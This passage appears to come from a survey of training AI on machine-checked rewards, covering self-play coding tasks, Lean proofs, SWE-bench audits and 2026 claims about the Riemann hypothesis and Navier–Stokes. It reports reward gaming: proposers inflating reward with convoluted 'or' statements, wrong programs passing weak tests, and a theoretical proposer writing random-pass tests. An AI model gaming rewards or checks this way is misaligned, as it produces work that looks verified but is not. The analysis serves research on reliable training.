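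It isn't obvious that learning to propose tasks contributed much. *CompassPlay*, a follow-up from September 2026, includes a comparison in which only the solver learns from rewards. The same model still writes the tasks, but nothing rewards it for writing good ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives these average scores:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% |
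| Solver rewards only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver rewards and Absolute Zero's proposer reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Solver rewards and CompassPlay's proposer reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The solver-only figures come from a single run and the last two rows from three runs each, so the differences between the rows are uncertain. Still, most of the improvement appeared without any proposer reward. One likely reason is that a model pretrained on human code already writes fairly sensible short programs, which make decent exercises. If so, much of the curriculum came indirectly from human code, even though no person wrote the individual tasks.

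CompassPlay's own reward is higher for tasks that would push the solver's settings in the same direction as training on a reference set. Cowsik and colleagues' self-play used a similar reward, based on the direction of the learner's recent progress. For CompassPlay's coding experiments, however, the reference set is 32 mathematics problems with solutions, taken from an existing collection. This tiny amount of outside data gives the proposer information about which skills somebody cares about, which the rules of Python can't supply. Researchers have tried the same proposer-and-solver method on formal proofs.

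In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial contest problems, solutions and tests, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 percent over eight attempts on the fifth version of LiveCodeBench and 55.8 percent on the sixth, which they say is better than larger models trained on real problems. These figures aren't directly comparable with Absolute Zero's, because the models and test conditions differ. The result suggests that models can practise at this level without new problems written by people. The process still depends on human records, because a language model that can write a believable contest problem has learned from text by people who wrote real ones.

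Artificial tasks also need trustworthy answers. Running a program in Python shows its output, but not whether it solves the stated problem. X-Coder has two verification steps meant to improve the solutions and tests, but any mistakes they miss lead to wrong rewards.

### Wrong programs that pass

Human-written tests have mistakes too. In C++, a standard 32-bit integer can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647. If the pair-counting program stores its total in one and the input is 200,000 zeros, the right answer is 19,999,900,000 and the program prints a wrong one. Random tests with large numbers rarely reveal this bug because they contain few pairs that cancel out. The test set has to include an input with more such pairs than the integer can count.

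A faulty test can also reject a correct program. If a problem sets a limit of 200,000 numbers but a test contains 300,000, a program that reserved only enough memory for the stated limit may fail. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found many such invalid tests in CodeContests, a widely used collection of contest problems.

They built their own collection of 456 problems from the olympiads and university contests, with over 30,000 human solutions, including at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones for each problem. They measure a set of tests by the share of correct programs it accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. After people had checked the programs that validate the inputs, tests written by a language model system accepted every correct program but rejected only 89.9 percent of the incorrect ones.

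Weak tests do most of their damage on problems near the edge of a model's ability, where letting even one in ten wrong programs pass can be disastrous for training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, that rate produces about 100 false passes for every real one. A group of eight attempts has a 0.8 percent chance of containing a real success, but a 57 percent chance of containing at least one false pass. If a wrong program is the only one in the group to pass, it gets the full advantage of +2.65, and the model learns to write more programs like it. On a problem that the model solves 80 percent of the time, only about 2.5 percent of the passing programs would be wrong.

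This calculation assumes that a model's wrong programs pass the tests as often as the wrong human-written ones in the collection, which nobody has shown. Models may make cruder mistakes that are easy to catch. They may also make the same mistake repeatedly, in which case one missing test would let nearly every wrong program pass.

Wang and colleagues recruited 67 experienced contest programmers to write tests that would catch the incorrect programs that still passed. The final tests reject every incorrect program in the collection and accept every correct one, but they could miss a mistake that none of those 30,000 programs contains.

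A computer can do some of this work without experts by running the slow pair-counting program, which is easy to get right, and the fast one on thousands of small inputs and comparing their outputs. That would expose many errors, but not the overflowing total, because small inputs never produce one. A person, or a program trained on enough of other people's mistakes, has to come up with the input of 200,000 zeros. The computer can then check the fast program in seconds, with no need to wait for a customer complaint.

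## Formal mathematics judged by a proof checker

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike a set of tests, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a precise enough language. Many AI systems use the language Lean for this, together with Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have written in it.

### How Lean checks a proof

This theorem says that zero plus any natural number equals that number:

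```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The first line is the statement to be proved. It needs a proof, even though it looks obvious, because Lean defines addition by two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1, and neither directly covers 0 + *n*.

The other lines are tactics, instructions that split a goal into simpler ones or prove it outright. After each tactic, some goals may remain:

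| Step | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 + *n* = *n* |
| `induction n` | 0 + 0 = 0; and 0 + (*k* + 1) = *k* + 1, assuming 0 + *k* = *k* |
| `rfl` | 0 + (*k* + 1) = *k* + 1, assuming 0 + *k* = *k* |
| `rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]` | Nothing |

The tactic `rfl` proves 0 + 0 = 0 by computing both sides. The last line regroups 0 + (*k* + 1) as (0 + *k*) + 1, then uses the assumption `ih` to replace 0 + *k* with *k*, which makes both sides the same.

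Tactics can be long and complicated programs, and some will have bugs. Lean therefore uses them only to build a complete proof in a much simpler internal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If a buggy tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can write another one and use it to check the same proof.

An author can get a theorem past Lean's checker without a full proof by writing `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is useful in unfinished work, or by adding new axioms, which need no proof. Both are easy to find because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

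The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, shows why even a huge number of tests can't replace a proof. It concerns the inputs at which a certain function equals zero, whose positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The conjecture is that all these zeros lie on one line, apart from known exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* mentions a 2021 paper in which Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but a single zero anywhere else would make the conjecture false.

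A model can learn safely from very rare successes in formal mathematics, because a correct kernel accepts no false proofs. Even one success in a million attempts is usable for training, though getting that first success is difficult. On a programming contest problem that a model hardly ever solves, false passes can far outnumber real ones.

### AlphaProof's training loop

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, treats proving as a one-player game. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a position consists of the facts proved so far and the current goal, and a move is a tactic. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. A language model suggests moves, and AlphaZero's method of search and training improves it.

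AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength. A theorem prover has no opponent, so it needs a large supply of problems at many levels of difficulty, and people have written few problems in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company got around this:

1. It trained a Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, and applied it to about a million problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the size of the resulting collection as 80 million formal problems.
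2. For each formal problem, AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof.
3. Lean checks what it finds, and training on the verified proofs makes the language model better at suggesting moves.
4. The improved model then tries harder problems.

Translation errors do little harm to AlphaProof's training. A mistranslated problem differs from the original, but it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise on, whether it is true or false.

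*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes another stage for the hardest problems, called test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates millions of variants of the problem it has to solve and trains on them. For example, a variant of a problem about all whole numbers might cover only even numbers, or change a constant. Some variants are easy enough for the system to prove, and learning from them can enable it to prove the original. This takes days of computation for a single contest.

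At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The DeepMind systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

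People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation that is harmless in training would invalidate a contest solution, since the system might correctly prove the wrong theorem.

AlphaProof needed no live experience, but it did use human records. These included the formal proofs it started from, the million problems, and the text, mathematics and code used to train its language model. Google DeepMind says the project wouldn't have been possible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib.

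### Proofs in ordinary language

Formal provers have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the provers AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

Language models can also reach a high level without a proof checker. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contestants' time limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former IMO winners graded the proofs and that the model used no tools. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that anyone could train a model on proofs written in prose, because "you can't hire enough humans to grade those."

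OpenAI published few details of the training, so it isn't clear what graded the model's practice attempts. A second language model can grade prose proofs using few resources, but not reliably. Lean also uses few resources to check formal proofs, and its verdicts are exact.

### Systems that invent their own theorems

AlphaProof still depended on a million problems written by people. A system that also made up its own theorems would come closest to learning mathematics from rules alone. Poesia and colleagues tried this in *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), with an agent that builds up mathematics from only the axioms. STP, a self-play theorem prover by Dong and Ma (2025), instead invents new statements based on ones it has already proved.

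The proposer-and-solver method is in one way easier to apply to Lean than to programming, because Lean can check a proof of any well-formed statement, while a contest problem also needs tests. The hard part is finding statements worth proving. Infinitely many true statements are as trivial as 0 + 5 = 5, and the axioms don't distinguish these from the ones mathematicians care about.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied what happens when such a system runs for a long time. They took 3,323 formal problems and tried to solve as many as possible. Three copies of the same seven-billion-parameter model had different jobs. The proposer looked at an unsolved problem and wrote a simpler, related one. The solver attempted both, eight times each, with Lean as the judge. The third copy, the guide, scored how relevant and how cleanly stated the new problem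 was. The proposer's reward was

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

where *R*_solve is nearly the same as Absolute Zero's proposer reward, 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that the easiest 30 percent of problems in each batch also earn nothing.

Suppose the solver proves a convoluted statement in one of eight attempts and a clean one in four of eight. Without the guide, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for the convoluted statement and 0.5 for the clean one. If the guide scores them 0.2 and 0.9, the rewards become 0.175 and 0.45, so the proposer learns to write more statements like the clean one.

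When the researchers removed the guide, the proposer's conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the original problems, and more than 80 percent of them joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10 percent in the originals. To prove such a statement, the solver has to prove only one of the claims. Finding the right one can be hard enough to earn the proposer a good reward, but it probably teaches little about the target problem. For one target, the guided proposer produced a much more useful version that assumed a particular order of the side lengths, a case that a proof of the target has to cover.

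The unguided proposer also produced far more solvable problems, but it led to fewer solutions of the original problems. Anyone who judged progress by the number of proofs would still have preferred it.

The guide had little effect on the final result, though. From fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the system would level off after solving 67.1 percent of the problems with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this one is only a little larger. Giving the proposer the unsolved problems, which people had written, mattered more. When the proposer received neither those problems nor the guide's scores, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning without invented problems. The full system levelled off about 7 percent higher.

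Freezing the proposer, as AlphaProof does when it generates variants, avoided the drift, but the solver soon learned to solve everything the frozen proposer tended to write and then had little left to train on.

The training method for the solver can also stall the whole loop. When the solver was trained with a method that, like GRPO, compares attempts in groups, it became so predictable that it either always proved a given statement or never did. The proposer then got zero reward for every problem it invented, so it couldn't learn.

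After 200 rounds, the paper's small model had solved more of the problems than a model almost a hundred times larger. But the small model had about 1,600 attempts at each problem, with training in between, while the large model had four. This is good evidence that practice works on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model had become better at mathematics than the large one.

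The guide, a language model, also relied on human taste to recognise useless statements. To write its instructions, the researchers ran a long trial, read the resulting problems, noted what was wrong with them and told the guide to mark down problems with the same faults.

### Statements that don't mean what their authors intended

Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 machine-translated problems. They removed about a third because another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove. GPT-5 mini may have been wrong about some of them, but even half that error rate would be high.

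Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous than errors that make it impossible, because people notice an impossible statement when nobody can prove it. If a translator writes two contradictory assumptions, such as a number being both above 5 and below 3, then anything follows from them, and Lean will accept a short proof of what looks like a deep theorem.

Human experts make these mistakes too. *h1* (2026) describes a prover that settled eight targets from Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean. For two of them, both from a list called Written on the Wall II, the formal statements had to be corrected first. The other results cover only the exact statements in the collection. One is a variant of problem 138 on the list of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, so proving it doesn't settle every question under that number.

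Fixing the statements before the prover starts is a sensible precaution, because it prevents the prover from succeeding by changing the question. *LeanMarathon*, a system that turns research papers into Lean proofs, receives each paper with a separate file of target statements. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the system proved all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total and no use of `sorry`.

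The most thorough check of this kind so far concerned the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which says that for every complex number *s*,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\text{and}\quad s\neq 1,\quad\text{then}\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

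Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(*s*) is the real part of *s*. The statement needs the condition *s* ≠ 1 because ζ has no finite value at 1, but every function in Lean must return a value for every input. The final ½ is written `1 / 2`, which means a half here because Re(*s*) is a real number. With natural numbers it would mean 0, because Lean rounds their division down.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, on four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved exactly matches Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally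 proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Computers did nearly all of this. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent kernel checked the entire proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. He also found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Only vetting the statement needed human judgement. This was manageable because the statement is a few lines long, though it relies on Mathlib's definitions, and because the experts had vetted it before there was any proof to dispute.

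### Formal proofs that differ from the written ones

A correct Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that a written proof of the same theorem is right, even if a program produced the Lean proof from the written one.

*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case in which a Lean prover corrected an error in the proof it was formalising. The mathematicians had a draft proof from ChatGPT, and the prover, Aristotle, formalised all the results. They noticed afterwards that the draft was wrong, because a function that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs failed to do so in one case. Puzzled that the Lean proof had still gone through, they translated it back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's version.

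Something similar may have happened with a much bigger result. With *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

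Mathematicians who read the paper to understand the machine-checked argument may therefore have been studying a different argument, which nobody has checked. Comparing the two arguments takes people a long time, and the kernel can't do it because the paper isn't part of its input.

### The results of autumn 2026

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of 8 September was the first in a run of claims about famous problems. According to Hindustan Times, about 10,000 AI agents produced a proof that an outside force can make a fluid at rest reach infinite speed in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and the institute's rules allow the outside force. The institute said the question had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over the review.

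On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says OpenAI expanded these evaluations because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, says most of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

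Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the collection within a day, after a sign error was found in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. The rest had only prose proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of them might have problems.

Later that month, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Clay problem, about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The company says it has proved that the theory exists in the strict sense that mathematicians require. The other part of the problem, the "mass gap", remains open. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists confirms that the Lean code corresponds to the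 problem, but they say they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

The evidence for these results varies a good deal:

| Result | Written proof | Lean proof | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Published | Published | Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but it doesn't match the paper |
| The October manuscripts | Published, with three withdrawn | About 42% of main results | Little at the time of release |
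| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 1,147 pages, still unreleased after the committee's verdict | About a million lines, published | The committee, which OpenAI convened, matched the code to the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | A four-page note | 17 million lines, published | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified statement and proof |

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a Navier–Stokes result without any outside force, in a 79-page paper posted the same day as the Riemann proof. Nobody could fully check it at first because a file of numerical data for a key step was missing.

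The certified Riemann proof also settles one of the October claims. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one manuscript contains the claim that Riemann's function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The certified proof shows that all the zeros other than −2, −4 and so on have real part ½, so this claim is true whether or not the manuscript's argument works.

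These systems went well beyond the problems people had already solved, but how much people contributed is hard to measure. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts for the October manuscripts, so outsiders can't tell how many hints the prompts contained. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an advisory panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose this information.

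### Choosing what to prove and explaining it

Lean would mark a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct, just as it does a proof of 0 + *n* = *n*. A system that does mathematics people value has to learn which results matter from another source, and human records seem to be enough for most of this.

Textbooks and papers give definitions, examples and special cases for a well-known conjecture. A system can use these to test a formal statement of the conjecture, for instance by proving that it implies the expected consequences. But if a mathematician poses a new question in ambiguous words, only she knows what she meant, so somebody has to ask her.

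A closed loop can partly measure whether a definition is fruitful. A good definition shortens many statements and proofs, so a program could add one to a library and count the lines saved. But the count depends on which theorems are in the library. Mathlib contains theorems that people wanted. A library that a program filled with its own theorems might be full of long chains of "or", and the definitions that saved the most lines there would not be useful elsewhere.

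Importance depends even more on other people's interests, and sometimes on the physical world. The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems came out of physics. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the existence proof is a "very important milestone" but unlikely to change how physicists work, whereas a solution of the mass gap might. A system couldn't learn that by practising with the axioms, but it could by reading what physicists write, without running physical experiments itself.

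Explanation is harder to learn from records alone. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that the code "is full of garbage". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but said that a proof and the understanding of it are now different things. Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, and James Maynard of Oxford said, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

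A program can learn a lot about clear exposition from a century of good textbooks. It can also shorten a proof by itself, using Lean to check each shorter version, and Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out unnecessary. But a short proof can still be baffling, and the only way to find out whether number theorists understand an explanation is to have some of them read it. They will take much longer than 28 minutes to judge it. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider a solution for its prize until it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

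## Training software agents on tests in real repositories

Programmers write tests alongside their code, so most large software projects already contain a partial check on whether the code works. Developers can use those tests to train a language model as a software agent, a program that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps before it submits an answer.

### From a bug report to a closed loop

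Suppose a customer complains that the billing system counted 28 days in February 2028, which has 29. A training task built from this complaint has four parts:

- The repository snapshot is a copy of the project's code from just before anyone fixed the bug, on a sealed-off machine that can run it.
- The issue is the written complaint.
- The patch is a list of lines to add and remove. The agent has to write one, and the programmers' own patch serves as the reference solution.
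- The tests fall into two groups. Some fail on the snapshot and should pass once the bug is gone, such as a test that expects 29 days between 1 February and 1 March 2028. Others already pass and should keep passing, which catches patches that break something else.

The training loop is closed because a computer can apply the agent's patch, run the tests and restore the repository to its original state as often as the developers like. But people wrote the code, the issue report, the reference fix and the tests.

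SWE-bench, a collection of such tasks from 2023, made this format popular. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), SWE-bench problems come from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent sees the issue but not the tests. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the problems, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro is a later collection of longer tasks, 731 of them public. Researchers use these collections to measure agents. They build training tasks from other projects in much the same way.

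### Planting bugs and repairing them

Old bug reports are limited in number and don't get harder as the agent improves. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, first released in December 2025, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) have the model make its own tasks. A single language model with 32 billion parameters acts as both the proposer, which plants a bug, and the solver, which repairs it. The model receives only a sealed-off copy of a project and the software it depends on, with no issues or instructions for running the tests.

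1. The proposer explores the project, works out how to run its tests and chooses some that pass. It writes one script to run them and another to turn the output into a list of passes and failures.
2. It breaks the code, either by deleting substantial pieces or by undoing changes from the project's history. It then patches up whatever would stop the program from running at all.
3. It deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug, since real bugs often survive because no test covers them.
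4. A computer checks that the bug is usable.
5. The solver receives the broken code and the weakened tests, together with the changes that would restore the original tests. These changes are its specification. It gets no description in English.
6. The solver submits a patch. The system puts the original test files back, so tampering with them achieves nothing, and runs them. The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

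The checks in step 4 require that enough tests pass on the original code, that enough of those fail once the bug is in, and that weakening the tests hides some of the failures. To check that every file the proposer changed contributes to the failures, the system restores one changed file at a time and confirms that at least one failing test now passes. This also rejects bugs where two files must be repaired together before any test passes. Before the solver starts, the system deletes the project's version history, because it still contains the correct code.

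When the solver fails, its bad patch leaves the project broken in a new way. The system turns some of these failures into further tasks, which Wei and colleagues call higher-order bugs. From bugs made by deleting code, the solver mostly learns to write missing pieces. A partly correct fix looks more like a mistake a programmer would make. The system does this only once per bug, since further rounds would probably repeat bugs it already has.

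### The proposer's reward

The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{inject}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks}\\ -\alpha & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-(1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8 and typically gave the solver eight attempts:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
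|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.8 |

Absolute Zero's similar rule still paid a little for easy tasks, while this one penalises them. The table makes one success in eight look like the best target, but aiming for it is risky. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance, all eight fail about a third of the time and the proposer gets −0.8. For a true chance *p*, the average reward is

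$$1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8$$

which is highest, at 0.37, when *p* is about 0.26. (Wei and colleagues give the best value as around 0.2.) The reward therefore favours bugs that the solver fixes roughly one time in four.

In practice this careful design hardly mattered, since a proposer that earned +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other produced almost as good a solver. Wei and colleagues suspect that the proposer can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. The proposer's instructions mattered more. When the researchers simply asked for a bug, the proposer tended to change one line, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and the solver learned least from these bugs. Deleting large pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of old changes worked best.

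### Gains over human-written issues

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. The solver had practised only on bugs specified by tests, but both benchmarks describe bugs in English, so the improvement transferred to a different kind of specification.

Wei and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same projects and with the same settings, but used issues and tests that people had written or curated. The self-play model scored higher than this copy on both collections throughout training. The researchers conclude that tasks a model makes for itself give a richer learning signal than human ones.

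The result could also reflect flaws in the human tasks. In self-play, the solver is given the tests it has to pass, whereas a solver working from an issue can meet every requirement in the issue and still fail a hidden test that checks for something else. This makes the reward on human tasks less reliable. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also ran for only 150 training steps, though on 512 high-end graphics processors, so it is unclear whether the lead would last.

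In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a much smaller gain from their own version of the method. They used a different model and only 101 starting issues, and the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7 to 29.1 percent, a gain about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. Most of the bugs were too hard for the solver. In a diagnostic run with 63 bugs and four attempts at each, all four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt at a bug has the same result, so 79 percent of the bugs were useless for training. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 at least once. When they trained the solver on the stronger model's repairs and used its results to choose tasks, the score reached 31.7 percent.

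### What a Python interpreter can't teach

Wei and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why they start from real projects. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter, as Absolute Zero does, could learn every detail of how Python behaves, but not the much larger body of knowledge in real code that doesn't follow from the rules of Python.

Much of that knowledge is contingent. A billing program might contain the layout of a bank's payment file, one tax office's rounding rule, and a workaround for a fault in someone else's software. Programmers learned these facts from experience and wrote them into the code, so the code, like bug reports, contains second-hand experience of the world.

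Self-play SWE-RL therefore depends heavily on human records, even though it needs no human-written issues. People wrote the projects, and they wrote the tests too, because the checks accept only test files from the original project. The best way of planting bugs reuses changes that people made in the past, and the starting model had already learned from human text and code. The method does remove the work of collecting issues and matching each one to the right tests.

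Another reason to stay close to human code is that tests show whether a planted bug breaks a program, but not whether anyone would make that mistake. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let a seven-billion-parameter model plant any kind of bug in short programs, with only tests to check them. The model's repairs improved at first, but then got worse as it practised on increasingly odd bugs of its own, and the decline was greatest on bugs that came from people.

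Choi and colleagues then added 900 reference bugs, half written or edited by people and half ordinary mistakes by language models. The proposer earned a bonus for bugs that resembled these, and the solver trained directly on some of them. The average repair rate was 7 points higher than with plain self-play, though the gain on bugs from people was only 3.4 points. Those bugs weren't entirely natural, because annotators had put them in on request.

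### Limits of longer self-play

In Go, more self-play generally produces a stronger player, because one player can only gain at the other's expense. Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix that this doesn't hold for proposers and solvers, since a clever enough proposer can earn the maximum reward while the solver learns nothing.

If the proposer is free to write the tests, it can write one that ignores the code and passes at random 26 percent of the time. Its reward then averages 0.37 per bug, the maximum, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give the same result every time for the same code doesn't help much, because a test can compute a random-looking result from the text of the submitted code. Even with fixed tests, the proposer could plant a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver never finds it.

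Even without exploiting loopholes, a proposer can get stuck on one skill. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep setting problems with longer numbers. Each task is valid and about the right difficulty, but the solver practises only long multiplication.

These strategies are theoretical. Wei and colleagues don't report that their model found them, but they still recommend limiting self-play, basing it on varied real projects, and not using it to improve a model's English without fresh human text. As in Diplomacy, self-play doesn't reward the two players for keeping to ordinary English.

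### Proofs in place of tests

Tests cover only some inputs, a weakness that a proof checker would remove. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against a formal specification. The specification states which inputs the program must handle and what must be true of every output. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification on all permitted inputs.

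The proposer writes specifications, and for each one the solver writes a program and the hints Verus needs to complete a proof. Training uses only programs that Verus accepts. The proposer then receives a sample of earlier specifications, labeled from "easy" to "impossible" by how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty.

Verus can fail to find a proof for a correct program. Wilf and colleagues therefore avoided methods like GRPO, which would penalise the solver for such programs, and left those programs out of training.

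In the main transfer experiment, the proposer began with 274 specifications that earlier researchers had translated from another verification language and that ultimately came from human-written problems. A three-billion-parameter model then worked on two collections of short programming exercises that it hadn't practised, MBPP and HumanEval. These are the success rates for a single attempt:

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
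|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on the 274 starting problems only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play with new specifications | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| The same self-play, but training on unchecked programs | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without the checks, the self-play model's success rate fell by more than half. Generating thousands of extra problems helped little when the solver also trained on its wrong answers.

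During training, the proposer supplies most of the specifications, and they don't have to describe programs that anybody needs. When somebody does need a program, the specification has to capture what they need. If a specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The author also has to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. For the billing system, the author would also have to find out what its users expect.

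### Audits of SWE-bench

Human-written tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Despite the earlier review by experts, they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the problems.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One issue was a request for the Python tool pylint to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description. For example, the description of one task from the mathematics library SymPy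 covers a single fault, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

The percentages imply about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. An agent that resolved each issue exactly as written, without lucky guesses, would be very unlikely to score much above 84 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent.

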